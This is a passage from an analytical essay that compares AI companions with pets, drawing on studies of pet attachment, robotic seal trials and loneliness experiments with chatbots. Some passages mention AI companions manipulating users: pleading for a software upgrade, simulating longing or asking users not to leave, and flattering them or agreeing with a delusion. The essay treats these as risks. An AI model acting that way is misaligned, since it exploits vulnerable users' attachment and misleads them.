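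Results were also better for children. By the reviewers' count, nine of the 25 favourable studies were of children or adolescents. In one Australian study from the pandemic, children who were more attached to the family pet were more anxious. The reviewers include this study in their table, but write that no study linked stronger attachment in children to worse mental health. From university age onwards, stronger attachment typically went with worse mental health, with exceptions. In *Pet Attachment and Anxiety and Depression in Middle-Aged and Older Women*, which the reviewers count as partly favourable, women who were more attached to their dogs had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. Attachment to cats was not clearly linked to symptoms.

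Studies of attachment style gave more consistent results than studies of attachment strength. Anxious attachment to the pet was associated with poorer outcomes in 11 of the 14 studies that measured style, and avoidant attachment in five. Researchers find the same pattern in relationships between people. The result for anxious attachment is also partly to be expected, because people who worry about most things will probably report worrying about their pet on the questionnaire.

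Almost all the studies were cross-sectional, measuring attachment and mental health at one time. The two exceptions followed older Canadians and American adolescents over time, and neither found that attachment to pets made any difference. Most samples consisted of volunteers, mainly women and perhaps unusually fond of their animals, so the studies mostly compared very attached people with extremely attached people. In a German survey of 610 dog owners, for example, the average Lexington score was 56 out of a possible 69.

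A moderate bond with a pet may bring the most benefit. *Companion animal owner "types" identified using a large-scale international assessment* (Maupin, Dadousis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people with extremely weak bonds and people with extremely strong ones both seemed less able to build resilience. If benefits rise with attachment and then fall, samples of devoted owners would show mainly the fall, even though someone with a weak bond might still gain from a stronger one. The same would apply to AI companions, so a company would need to know how attached its users already were before deciding that they should be more attached.

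Dog owners with a stronger bond are more likely to report that their dog helps them. Maupin and colleagues analysed a survey of 19,084 dog and cat owners in ten countries, which HABRI and the animal health company Zoetis had commissioned, and sorted the dog owners into two groups. In the more strongly bonded group, 61% said their dog comforted them when they were sad, compared with 44% of the other group, and 52% said it made them less lonely, compared with 43%. But people who adore their dogs are likely to give them more credit, whether or not the dogs help them more.

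### Three explanations for the link with distress

Three explanations could account for the greater distress among people who are more attached to their pets. Lonely or troubled people may form stronger bonds, intense bonds may cause harm, or some other factor may increase both attachment and distress. These explanations lead to different predictions, and only the second is a reason to fear strong bonds.

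| Explanation | What comes first | What a stronger bond would do |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation: lonely or distressed people bond harder | Loneliness or distress | No harm, and perhaps some relief |
| Harm: the bond crowds out people or brings worry | The bond | More loneliness or distress |
| A third factor, such as age or temperament | The third factor | Nothing |

In *The relationship between attachment to pets and mental health*, Lass-Hennemann, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) describe how people who could not form secure relationships in childhood may compensate by turning to animals, which seem more reliable and less threatening. They cite earlier research in which insecurely attached children under social stress benefited more from the presence of a therapy dog than of a friendly adult.

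In the German survey by Lass-Hennemann and colleagues, owners with stronger bonds to their dogs had slightly more symptoms of distress, a correlation of 0.16. They were also less comfortable depending on other people and more afraid of rejection, and people with those traits had far more symptoms. When the researchers controlled for these traits, the bond with the dog was not significantly associated with distress.

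Northrope and colleagues' survey of 607 dog owners repeated this test with roughly equal numbers of men and women. Attachment strength had a correlation of only 0.13 with symptoms, so it accounted for less than 2% of their variation. Anxious attachment to people had a correlation of 0.57 with symptoms. When the model included the owners' relationships with people, the link between attachment strength and symptoms fell by about half, from 0.20 to 0.09. The remaining link was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it might be as high as 0.19, so relationships with people may not explain the whole link. In an exploratory analysis, the link between attachment strength and symptoms appeared only in women.

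Both research teams' results fit compensation, but they could also arise if a strong bond with a pet does harm. Devotion to a dog might lead people to rely less on friends, then to trust them less, and so to become unhappy. Distrust of people would again account for the link between devotion to the dog and distress. Both teams acknowledge that their surveys cannot establish which causes which.

Anxious attachment to the dog raises the same difficulty. Among the 607 owners, it correlated with both symptoms (0.39) and attachment strength (0.37). If it were the only link between strength and symptoms, their expected correlation would be 0.37 × 0.39, or 0.14, close to the observed 0.13. In a model that included both anxious attachment and strength, strength had no detectable link with symptoms (p = 0.93). This could mean that a strong bond is harmless as long as it isn't anxious. But loving a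 dog intensely may make people anxious about it, and controlling for that anxiety would then hide the harm.

Age is a simpler third factor. Younger owners in the German survey were both more attached (a correlation of −0.22 between age and attachment) and more distressed (−0.24). The product of these correlations is 0.05, so age alone could account for about a third of the 0.16 correlation between attachment and distress. *The Impact of Psychosocial Factors on the Human—Pet Bond* also reports stronger attachment among younger dog owners and those who live in cities. A study that leaves out such factors may wrongly attribute young owners' distress to their attachment to a pet.

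The Swiss survey described earlier has some evidence on compensation. Marti and colleagues asked 1,105 people with pets or regular animal contact whether the animal they felt closest to helped them through tough times and made them feel loved. People who felt more supported reported slightly more loneliness. Each additional point on the 12-point support scale was associated with 0.02 points more loneliness on a five-point scale, or about a quarter of a point between no support and the maximum. Marti and colleagues describe this result as significant in their discussion, but their results table gives p = 0.083, so the evidence is weak. People who felt more supported also reported slightly lower psychological well-being, but this was not significant either. The University of Lucerne's summary wrongly links felt support to higher well-being.

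The result fits compensation, since lonely people might well lean on an animal more. Time spent with the animal was unrelated to loneliness and, if anything, was associated with slightly better well-being. This is some evidence against displacement, because if time with a pet replaced time with people, those who spent the most time with their animals should have been lonelier. Marti and colleagues also report that attachment strength was unrelated to loneliness, life satisfaction and well-being. However, their statistical procedure dropped attachment from those models before the final analysis, which can happen when a similar measure, such as felt support, carries much of the same information.

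Following people over time should show whether the bond or the distress comes first. In *Pet Ownership, Pet Attachment, and Longitudinal Changes in Psychological Health*, Friedmann, Gee and colleagues (2025) used records on 596 people aged 50 or over from the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging, which had followed them for an average of seven and a half years. Pet owners became happier and less anxious, while people without pets became less happy and more anxious. But owners' mental well-being, measured on a scale largely about emotional health and social life, fell faster than non-owners'.

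Among the 178 owners, mental well-being declined faster in those who were more attached to their pets (p = 0.012). An extra 15 points on the Lexington scale was associated with an additional yearly decline about as large as the average decline in the whole sample. Attachment was not linked to changes in anxiety, depression or happiness. In earlier work on the same cohort, more attached owners had slower declines in physical function and in some mental abilities.

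This is weak evidence of harm because the researchers measured attachment only once, at a visit between 2017 and 2020, and the changes they analysed went back as far as ten years before it. Some owners may have grown closer to their pets because their social lives had already shrunk. Friedmann and colleagues do suggest that a strong bond could hurt owners, for example by making them worry about losing the animal or reluctant to leave it. They cite a survey in which almost a quarter of older pet owners had turned down visits to family or friends for the animal's sake. Those owners did give up time with people for a pet, but the survey does not establish that this caused the decline in Baltimore.

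Dog walking had a clearer connection with anxiety and depression than attachment did. Anxiety and depression rose among dog owners who did not walk their dogs and stayed about level among those who did. Illness could also explain this, since it can keep people indoors and make them anxious or depressed.

### Why counting studies cannot settle it

It is tempting to treat the 48 unfavourable studies and the 27 favourable ones as votes. But a bond that helps people can produce unfavourable results if the people who need help bond harder. In the simplest case, where loneliness affects both the bond and distress:

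observed link = effect of the bond on distress + (effect of loneliness on the bond × effect of loneliness on distress)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rise of one standard deviation in loneliness strengthens the bond by 0.4 standard deviations and raises distress by 0.5. Loneliness then adds 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, to the observed link between bond and distress. If a stronger bond reduces distress by 0.10, researchers will see a link of +0.10 and report that attached owners are worse off. If it reduces distress by 0.20, they will see no link, and if it reduces distress by 0.30, they will see a benefit of only 0.10. A real benefit could therefore appear in any row of the review's results, and so could a real harm if cheerful people bond more readily with their pets.

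Counting studies also gives a study of 27 children the same weight as one with thousands of participants. If the true correlation is 0.13, as in the survey of 607 dog owners, a study needs about 460 owners for an 80% chance of detecting it, and with 100 owners the chance is about one in four. Many of the 33 studies that found no relationship were too small to reliably detect a weak link, because 15 had fewer than 100 owners and at most three had 460 or more.

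Northrope, Ruby and Howell cite a study that better supports the idea that a stronger bond brings more benefit. New dog owners in the study reported better general health than people without dogs, and the difference was larger for those who were more attached to their dogs. But better health may have led to the attachment, since a healthy person may have more energy to enjoy a new dog. On present evidence, studies of pets do not show whether making users more attached to an AI companion would leave them better or worse off.

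To settle the question, researchers would have to change the strength of the bond and see what happened to the owner. That is hard to do with a dog but fairly easy with an AI companion, because researchers can make the system warmer or colder, as they did in the British trial.

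## How far AI companions resemble pets

The third premise is that AI companions resemble pets in the respects that matter. People can come home to either, tell it about a bad day and expect no criticism. But an AI companion doesn't need a walk, can't sit on anybody's lap, and stays under its maker's control after the sale.

### Darling's case for thinking of robots as animals

Kate Darling, a robotics researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued in her book *The New Breed* (2021) that animals are a better model for robots than humans are. In an interview by Kozlov, *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, she says that people compare robots with humans almost automatically, although artificial intelligence works very differently from human intelligence. Like robots, animals sense, decide and learn for themselves, and people have long worked with animals because their skills differ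 from ours.

People's fears about a robot depend on what they compare it to. Someone who thinks of it as an artificial person will worry that it will replace a friend or a nurse. But if an uncle gets a dog, Darling says, nobody expects him to give up his human relationships, since the dog is an addition to them.

Darling's evidence comes from the history of pets. She told Selinger (2021), in *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, that when dogs began to join American families, some psychologists thought too much involvement with them would make people less capable of warm human relationships and perhaps even stop them from having babies. She thinks these fears were obviously wrong, because people are social enough to form new relationships without weakening old ones.

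Families and friendships have clearly survived the arrival of pets, but some owners still lose human contact, such as the older owners, described earlier, who turned down visits for their animal's sake. Darling was writing before ChatGPT existed, mostly about machines that can't hold a conversation, such as robot vacuum cleaners. A dog can't discuss its owner's divorce, so the owner still has a reason to phone a friend. Someone with an AI companion may have less reason to, because it can discuss the divorce all night. Darling's argument is strongest for machines that are unlike people, so it is weaker for AI companions, which companies train to talk like people.

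Darling told Kozlov that the danger with these bonds is "humans exploiting humans", since social robots are emotionally persuasive and companies may use them to manipulate customers. Selinger asked her about an example from Woodrow Hartzog, a privacy scholar whose family calls its robot vacuum cleaner Rocco. A more lifelike Rocco might one day cough and say that it will die unless the family buys a software upgrade. Darling called the problem urgent and wanted consumer protection law to address it before designers worked out how to make compelling robots. Her comparison with animals is a reason to be less alarmed when people love a machine, but she doesn't use it to justify companies cultivating that love.

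### De Freitas's seven features

De Freitas compares AI companions with pets directly, along with three other things to which people become attached. In his table, "yes" can mean that a feature is only partly present:

| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal (responds to the person) | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Empathetic | | | | yes | yes |
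| Available on demand | yes | | yes | | yes |
| Sentient | | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Validating | | | | yes | yes |
| Non-judgmental | | | yes | | yes |
| Elicits caregiving | | | yes | yes | yes |

Only AI companions have all seven features. De Freitas therefore calls them "hyper attachment objects", meaning that they provoke attachment behaviour with unusual force.

The table is a useful list of similarities, but it doesn't show how strong an attachment will be. By a simple count, pets and humans each have five features, and a favourite mug and a film star each have one. De Freitas doesn't say how much each feature contributes, and he leaves out some that favour animals. If the list included touch, real dependence on the owner and the animal's own attachment, pets would have eight features and AI companions would still have seven. His own evidence doesn't match the count, since Replika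 users expected to mourn a pet more than their AI companion, even though AI companions have more of the listed features.

Some of the individual entries are doubtful too. Pets get no mark for empathy, which De Freitas defines as appearing to understand and respond to a person's emotions. Many dogs appear to do this. In an experiment by Custance and Mayer (2012), 18 dogs watched their owner or a stranger cry, hum or talk. Most of the dogs approached the person who was crying, and far fewer approached someone who was humming. They may have learned that people who cry give them affection, but the definition only requires the appearance of empathy, so dogs deserve at least a partial mark. An AI companion also responds to the reason someone is upset, whereas a dog may notice that its owner is crying but can't tell why.

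De Freitas's table uses "sentient" to mean that people perceive something as having an inner life, agency or mental states, whereas the word usually means able to feel. That use is reasonable in a theory of attachment, because people respond to what they believe. But it gives a dog and a chatbot the same mark, although a dog can suffer and it is an open question whether any AI system feels anything. People may also become attached to something without believing it is sentient. Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019), in *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, quote a care-home resident who said of a robot seal, "I know it is an inanimate object but I can't help but love her".

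De Freitas is also inconsistent about caregiving. He writes that AI companions are unique in engaging people's urge to give care, and that other attachment targets largely lack this feature, but his table credits both pets and humans with it. The table is right, since feeding and protecting an animal is much of what owning one involves. AI companions differ from pets in that they can only simulate having needs.

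His broader claim may still be right about some users. But most people who tried Replika and felt nothing have stopped using it, so ratings from active users will exaggerate how strongly AI companions attract people in general.

### Differences that affect the benefits

Exercise is the clearest thing a user of an AI companion misses compared with a dog owner, though cat owners get little exercise from their pets either. The Australian and Baltimore studies suggested that some of the benefit of having a dog may come from walking it. *From Dogs to Robots* (Dai, Ting and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 randomised trials of dogs and robotic pets for depression in 1,073 older people. The largest improvement, 4.82 standard deviations more than no treatment, came from programmes that combined a dog with walking practice. That is too large to take literally, because it would make the average participant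 less depressed than practically everyone in the comparison group, and only five of the 20 trials had a low risk of bias. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence on walking. An AI companion can suggest a walk, but its suggestion is easier to ignore than a dog waiting by the door.

Routine and a sense of purpose depend on the pet's needs. Someone has to get up and feed the animal even when nothing else seems worth getting up for, and Dai and colleagues suggest that this responsibility helps depressed people feel capable. These needs are also a burden, which may be why Hungarians whose households got a dog became less calm. An AI companion spares its user the vet bills and early mornings, but a user who responds to its prompts for attention has not looked after anyone. A pet also gets tired, hungry or bored, which limits how long it can provide company, while an AI companion has no such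 limits unless its maker adds them.

Dogs also bring their owners into contact with strangers, who stop to greet the dog and end up talking to the owner. An AI companion on a phone does nothing similar, and most people would rather keep their conversations with it private. This difference matters if pets relieve loneliness mainly by helping people meet, but there is some evidence that they don't. Banks and Banks (2005) arranged dog visits for 33 residents of care facilities, some individually and some in groups. Loneliness fell more among residents who saw the dog alone, so Banks and Banks concluded that socialising was not the main reason the visits helped. The sample was small, and residents who meet a dog indoors miss the encounters that owners have on a walk. Still, the result slightly favours AI companions, because it suggests that some of the benefit comes from time alone with the animal.

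People spend much of their time with a pet stroking it or having it lean against them. A text or voice companion can't provide any benefit that depends on physical contact.

The effects of speech are harder to judge. In a 1991 study, Allen and colleagues asked 45 women to do mental arithmetic at home, either alone, with a close friend or with their dog. The women's physical stress response was weakest with the dog and strongest with the friend. The friend was presumably supportive, but could tell when an answer was wrong. An AI companion could tell too, though users may expect less criticism from it than from a friend. Silence may therefore be an advantage that a talking companion lacks, as Friedmann's group suspected.

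Unlike a pet, an AI companion can help with a decision or explain a medical letter, but it can also flatter. In *Can an AI Be Your Friend?* (2025), the philosopher Evan Arnet points out that a dog never pretends to be human, while companies build chatbots to act like friends who agree. A dog's affection doesn't endorse its owner's beliefs. If a man is convinced that his family is plotting against him, a chatbot can tell him he is right. Pets make people feel accepted, which De Freitas rightly treats as separate from validation, because people can feel accepted without being told that their beliefs are correct.

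A pet can also feel something for its owner. Many people value being loved as well as feeling loved, and only a creature with feelings can love them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has therefore objected that robot pets comfort people by deceiving them. People might still be comforted without believing that the robot loves them, as was the resident who loved a robot seal. But an owner who values the dog's affection because it is real would not get the same thing from an AI companion, even if a mood questionnaire showed no difference.

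Finally, nobody can change a pet's personality remotely. A breeder influences what a puppy is like but has no control once it goes home with its owner. Pet-food companies want owners to adore their animals, but they can't make a cat more demanding when a subscription is due for renewal. The maker of an AI companion, however, can change its manner, raise its price or withdraw it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists vulnerability to a product's closure and the lack of a natural end to the relationship as two of four traits that could do serious harm. A dog will die after ten or fifteen years, but an AI companion may last for fifty years or close next month, and the user doesn't decide which. Feeling secure with a companion depends on its staying the same, which a pet does much more reliably.

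### People designed pets too

Defenders of AI companions can reply, largely correctly, that people also designed pets to be lovable. Dogs descend from wolves, and over at least 15,000 years people have mostly fed, kept and bred the animals they got on with. Much of this was unplanned, especially at first. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began deliberately breeding farm foxes solely for tameness. Within a few generations, some cubs were wagging their tails and whimpering for human attention. His foxes came from fur farms where breeding had already changed them, so the experiment is a poor guide to how quickly wolves became dogs, but it shows that selection can produce animals that seek human company.

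Dogs' faces may have changed too. Kaminski and colleagues (2019) dissected the heads of six dogs and four wolves. All the dogs had a well-developed muscle that raises the inner eyebrow, while the wolves had only a few scattered fibres in its place. The movement makes the eyes look larger and resembles a sad human expression. In an earlier study of 27 shelter dogs, Waller and colleagues (2013) found that dogs that raised their eyebrows more often at a visitor were adopted sooner. Kaminski's group proposed that people had unconsciously favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows over thousands of years. But anatomists reported in 2024 that African wild dogs, which were never domesticated, have a similar muscle, so wolves may have lost it instead.

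The reply succeeds against anyone who objects to AI companions simply because a company designed them to be appealing, since the same objection would apply to spaniels, which were also bred to be appealing. But the worst cases in dog breeding suggest that some design for attachment is unacceptable. Pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs have the round heads, large eyes and short noses of human babies. Many of them struggle to breathe, because breeders have shortened the skull more than the soft tissue inside it.

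Packer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,168 owners of these three breeds, who reported extremely strong bonds with their dogs. About a fifth of the dogs had already had surgery for a problem related to their body shape, yet 71% of owners described their dog's health as very good or the best possible. The owners' affection therefore didn't lead them to notice the harm, and may have made it harder to see. Buyers also kept the breeds popular, so breeders profited from the feature that made the dogs ill. The Netherlands has since restricted breeding from dogs with very short muzzles, which limits how far breeders can breed for an appealing face.

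If an AI companion's appealing design harms anyone, it is usually the user. Very attached users may be no better than pug owners at judging whether the relationship is harming anyone, so a company can't rely on their satisfaction as evidence that the relationship is safe.

Breeding is also slow, and it can't tailor a dog to each owner. A dog makes much the same face at everyone, and a breeder who wants a more appealing one has to wait for another generation. A company can test two versions of an AI companion on thousands of users in a week, keep the one that holds their attention better and adapt it to each person. The rise in relationship-seeking that Kirk and colleagues measured suggests how quickly such systems can change. People have made serious mistakes in breeding pugs even after thousands of years of living with dogs, and they have had far less time to learn what living with AI companions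 is like.

### Trials of live and robotic animals

Researchers have tested part of the resemblance by giving people artificial animals. Banks, Willoughby and Banks (2008), in *Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes*, compared visits from a trained dog with visits from AIBO, Sony's robot dog. According to *Trends and Effectiveness of ICT Interventions for the Elderly to Reduce Loneliness*, 13 residents were visited by the dog, 12 by the robot and 13 by neither. All were lonely at the start and had no serious cognitive impairment. The half-hour visits took place once a week for eight weeks.

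Residents visited by the dog or the robot became less lonely than those without visits, and the two visited groups did not differ significantly. But with groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a difference of more than about 1.1 standard deviations, so the dog could have been considerably better without the researchers noticing. According to Abbott and colleagues, the robot also stayed in its cradle during the visits, which makes its success more surprising.

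The robot may not have caused the effect. Marian Banks brought both the dog and the robot to the residents, while the comparison group had no visitor at all. Although Banks didn't interact with the residents, Sara Kiesler, a specialist in human-computer interaction, suggested in a news report carried by Dawn that the human visitor might explain the effect. Reviewers also disagree on whether the study was a randomised trial. Abbott and colleagues treat it as one, but *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing* classes it as non-randomised.

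Residents became attached to both visitors, with average general attachment scores of 25.5 for the dog and 23.1 for the robot. The most relevant finding for design is that loneliness did not fall further among those who were more attached. Banks and colleagues concluded that attachment was not the reason the visits helped. If they are right, making the robot more lovable would not have reduced loneliness any further. But only 25 people had visits, so a correlation had to reach about 0.4 to be significant, and the study could easily have missed a modest link.

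In *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, Robinson, Macdonald and colleagues (2013) tested Paro, a furry robot that looks like a baby harp seal and responds to touch. They randomly assigned 40 residents of an Auckland care facility to either twice-weekly, hour-long group sessions with Paro or ordinary activities such as crafts and bingo. After 12 weeks, loneliness had fallen significantly in the Paro group compared with the other group. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists 17 people in each group and reports no main effect on quality of life.

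Residents also talked to Paro and touched it more than they did the facility's dog. The comparison was unfair because staff led the Paro sessions and encouraged residents to pass the seal around, while the dog was a familiar presence that came and went. More residents joined in conversations about Paro than about the dog, so part of the benefit may have come from talking to each other. A companion that each resident used alone on a phone would not provide that benefit.

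The largest of these trials, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017), had a better comparison. It randomly assigned 28 Australian care facilities, with 415 participants with dementia, to one of three conditions: a working Paro (138 residents), the same seal with its robotic functions disabled (140), or usual care (137). Residents in the first two groups spent 15 minutes with the seal three times a week for ten weeks, and the assistant who brought it left them alone with it. The visit, the fur and the weight were the same in both groups, so any difference between them must come from the robot's behaviour.

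Over the ten weeks, residents with the working seal looked at it more (0.61 standard deviations) and talked to it slightly more (0.29) than residents with the switched-off seal, but they did not have significantly better moods or less agitation. Compared with residents receiving usual care, they showed a little more pleasure (0.20) and slightly less agitation on video (0.12). Ratings by care staff showed no difference in agitation between the three groups, but staff rated only about half the residents.

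The week-by-week results show a difference between attention and enjoyment. Effects are in standard deviations, and "none" means no significant difference:

| Week | Pleasure, working seal against usual care | Pleasure, working against switched-off seal | Looking at the seal, working against switched-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.60 | none | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.35 | none | 0.68 |

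The working seal held residents' attention better throughout, but after the first week it no longer gave them detectably more pleasure than a soft toy. Five weeks after the sessions ended, its advantage over usual care in pleasure had also disappeared. Anger was more common with the working seal than with usual care in weeks one and five, usually because a session interrupted something, another resident kept handling the seal, or an assistant took it away. Moyle and colleagues advised that a soft toy may be enough when money is short.

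More frequent sessions may help, though perhaps mainly by easing caregivers' burden. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, 85 people with dementia used the seal by themselves once or three times a week for a month. Caregivers' burden fell significantly in the three-session group. The difference in residents' symptoms also favoured that group but wasn't significant (p = 0.068).

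Reviews that combine the trials differ in their results on loneliness. Abbott and colleagues pooled Banks's and Robinson's studies and estimated a reduction of 0.51 standard deviations, with a range from a reduction of 1.24 to an increase of 0.22. They also found a small reduction in agitation with Paro and no clear effect on depression or quality of life. In interviews, however, residents and staff often described less loneliness and better lives. Pet owners' beliefs about the benefits of their pets are similarly more positive than their questionnaire results.

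*Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) covered 19 studies and 1,083 older people, and found an average reduction in loneliness of 0.59 standard deviations with social robots of all kinds. Effects were larger in institutions than in people's own homes, perhaps because care-home residents have less company to begin with. If so, the results would be a poor guide to how a robot would affect a young adult who lives with friends.

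For depression, Dai and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit from live dogs (2.04 standard deviations) but not from robotic pets (1.21). The difference between the two estimates is 0.83, and a rough calculation from their published ranges puts the uncertainty at about 1.9 either way. The trials are therefore compatible both with dogs being much better than robotic pets and with no difference between them.

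### What the trials can show about companions that talk

An artificial animal can comfort some people, at least for a few weeks, even when they know it is a machine. This supports the third premise, because it suggests a companion doesn't have to be alive to provide some of what a pet provides. But the robots in these trials resembled pets far more closely than an AI companion does. Residents could hold Paro, and neither Paro nor AIBO gave advice, agreed with a delusion or asked anybody to stay.

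The few direct comparisons between robotic pets and conversational robots are inconclusive. *Digital bridges to social connection* pooled two trials of each. Robotic pets reduced loneliness by 1.17 standard deviations and conversational robots by 0.08, with a range for the latter from a reduction of 0.64 to an increase of 0.48. Based on these figures, the difference between the two kinds of robot is not quite significant (p is about 0.08). It could also partly reflect differences between participants, since one of the conversational trials involved younger people with mental health problems. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash included more studies and found no significant difference between pet robots, humanoid robots and voice assistants.

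The circumstances of use differ even more. Most residents in these trials were in their eighties and had short scheduled sessions with a robot that belonged to the facility or the researchers. An AI companion's user typically chooses it, pays for it and can talk to it for hours in private. Abbott and colleagues cite reports that even in care homes, where use is more controlled, some residents became so attached to a robot that the attachment harmed them and their relationships with other residents.

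Moyle's switched-off seal is probably the most useful idea for designing AI companions, because it separates the value of having company from that of a particular behaviour. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025) uses the same approach with LOVOT, a small wheeled robot. Some residents get a version that moves around and starts interactions, some get one that sits still and responds only to touch, and others get no robot. A company could test an AI companion the same way by keeping the conversation and removing only the simulated longing or the appeals not to leave. It would need to measure users' well-being as well as the time they spend, since Paro's movements kept residents looking long after the movements had stopped adding to their pleasure.

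## Whether AI companions relieve loneliness

Replika's chief executive and investors all suggested, in interviews for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), that people use the app because they are lonely and that it makes them less lonely. Pet owners make similar claims about their animals, but research comparing owners with other people has given those claims little support. Claims about AI companions should be tested the same way, by comparing users with people who don't use them.

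Momentary loneliness is how lonely a person feels right now, and lasting loneliness is how lonely they are from week to week. A good phone call can relieve momentary loneliness for an evening without changing lasting loneliness. In experiments, a conversation with an AI companion usually reduces momentary loneliness. But of four trials that lasted two weeks or more and compared people who used AI for company with people who did not, loneliness fell more with the AI in only one, and it rose in the largest.

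### Relief after a single conversation

De Freitas and colleagues paid online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways and to rate their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale. The AI companion, Jessie, was a chatbot built on GPT-3. Some participants talked to Jessie after being told it was a person, and the researchers analyzed only the 37% of this group who believed it.

| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
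|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to an AI companion they thought was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Loneliness fell significantly in all three groups that had a conversation, but not in the YouTube group (p = 0.064). The widely repeated finding that an AI companion relieves loneliness as well as a stranger does comes from this result. The two reduced loneliness by almost the same amount, but the difference is uncertain by about 6.6 points either way, by a rough calculation from the published figures. Talking to a person could therefore have been twice as effective. The AI companion's 3.7-point advantage over YouTube is also uncertain by nearly 5 points. The researchers excluded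 about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, but report the same pattern with them included.

Doing nothing is a weak comparison because it made people lonelier. People in that group had to sit for 15 minutes without any device and without talking to another person or a pet. Some of the AI companion's advantage therefore comes from the rise in that group's loneliness.

A larger experiment with 1,381 people tested what makes the conversations helpful. Everyone talked to GPT-4, but the model was given different instructions for different groups. A caring version reduced loneliness by 8.7 points. A formal assistant that gave no emotional responses reduced it by 2.1 points, and a chatbot that helped only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar made no significant difference.

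De Freitas and colleagues attribute most of the caring version's advantage to feeling heard, meaning the sense that someone has understood what you said and received it with attention, empathy and respect. People gave the caring version 71 out of 100 for this, the assistant 25 and the arithmetic chatbot 12. In the researchers' statistical model, feeling heard accounted for 6.1 points of the caring version's advantage over the assistant. Ratings of how competently it conversed accounted for 1.2 points. (The working paper gives 2.7 for competence, but it seems to have swapped this figure with the one for the arithmetic chatbot, because the ratio between the two matches the gaps in the competence ratings only if they change places.)

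The experiment is good evidence that the caring instructions caused the extra relief, because the researchers assigned them at random. It is weaker evidence that feeling heard contributed to the relief, because the researchers measured both after the conversation, and someone whose mood has improved may rate the chatbot as a better listener. The caring version also helped without pleading with users or claiming to miss them, so the result supports warmth and attention more than the other features that make people attached.

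Asking people about loneliness before a conversation might prompt them to report an improvement afterwards. In a further experiment with 713 people, De Freitas and colleagues asked only afterwards, and those who had talked to the caring version still reported less loneliness (25.6) than those who had talked to the arithmetic chatbot (36.9). *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the published version of the research, adds that distraction and confiding in someone do not explain the effect on their own.

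Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school summary of the work, reports that the loneliest people gained the most. That may be true, but people who score unusually high on one loneliness questionnaire tend to score lower on the next, whatever they do in between. A comparison with equally lonely people who did something else would be more convincing.

### Why the relief did not build up over a week

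De Freitas and colleagues then asked people to talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. This version of Jessie used GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. Among the 314 people who finished, the average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it. A control group of 362 people only answered the loneliness questions each day. Users' scores after a conversation were significantly lower than the control group's on four of the seven days.

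Loneliness also fell over the week, by 0.9 points a day among the users and by 1.4 points a day in the control group, who had no chatbot. The users' decline is therefore not evidence that the chatbot's benefit grew. The researchers suggest that a daily check-in may itself feel caring.

The best test of a lasting benefit in this experiment is how lonely users were just before each conversation, about a day after the previous one. Their loneliness averaged 36.6, no better than that of the control group, who had never used the app and whose average the published results imply was about 36. De Freitas acknowledges in his later paper that the benefits do not accumulate and that the relief is acute rather than durable.

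Short-lived relief is still worth having, and someone who is lonely every evening might reasonably want it every evening. But because the relief fades, a person could come back daily for months without becoming any less lonely overall. The company would have a loyal customer but couldn't tell from the visits whether the product was helping.

Since loneliness fell in the control group, a fall in a study without one may not be due to the chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but everybody used ChatGPT, so it might have fallen anyway. In a New York pilot programme, nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but this doesn't show that the chatbot helped unless a similar group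 without it did worse.

### Trials lasting two weeks or more

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia ran a two-week trial with 296 students in their first semester, when many people are lonely. They randomly assigned each student to one daily activity: texting another first-year student, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing a one-sentence diary entry (UBC Psychology, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted another student and by around 2% in each of the other groups (404 Media, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). Only the fall among those who texted another student was statistically significant.

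Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show care in return when talking to a person. Li thinks showing care may be what was missing with Sam, because people need to feel that they matter to someone. If she is right, any companion that gives support without needing it has the same problem.

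De Freitas notes that the student pairs in the trial had met briefly in person before they began texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Both could have made the human partner look better. But the meeting does not affect the comparison between Sam and the diary, which showed no lasting difference either. De Freitas also suggests that a fellow student can introduce someone to a wider social network. That is a real advantage of people over software more than a flaw in the trial, and it may explain why a student on the same campus did better than the anonymous online worker in his own experiment.

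The result may not apply to everyone. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated older adults. The trial was also too small to rule out a slight benefit. With 296 students split between three groups, it could easily have missed a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between the Sam and diary groups.

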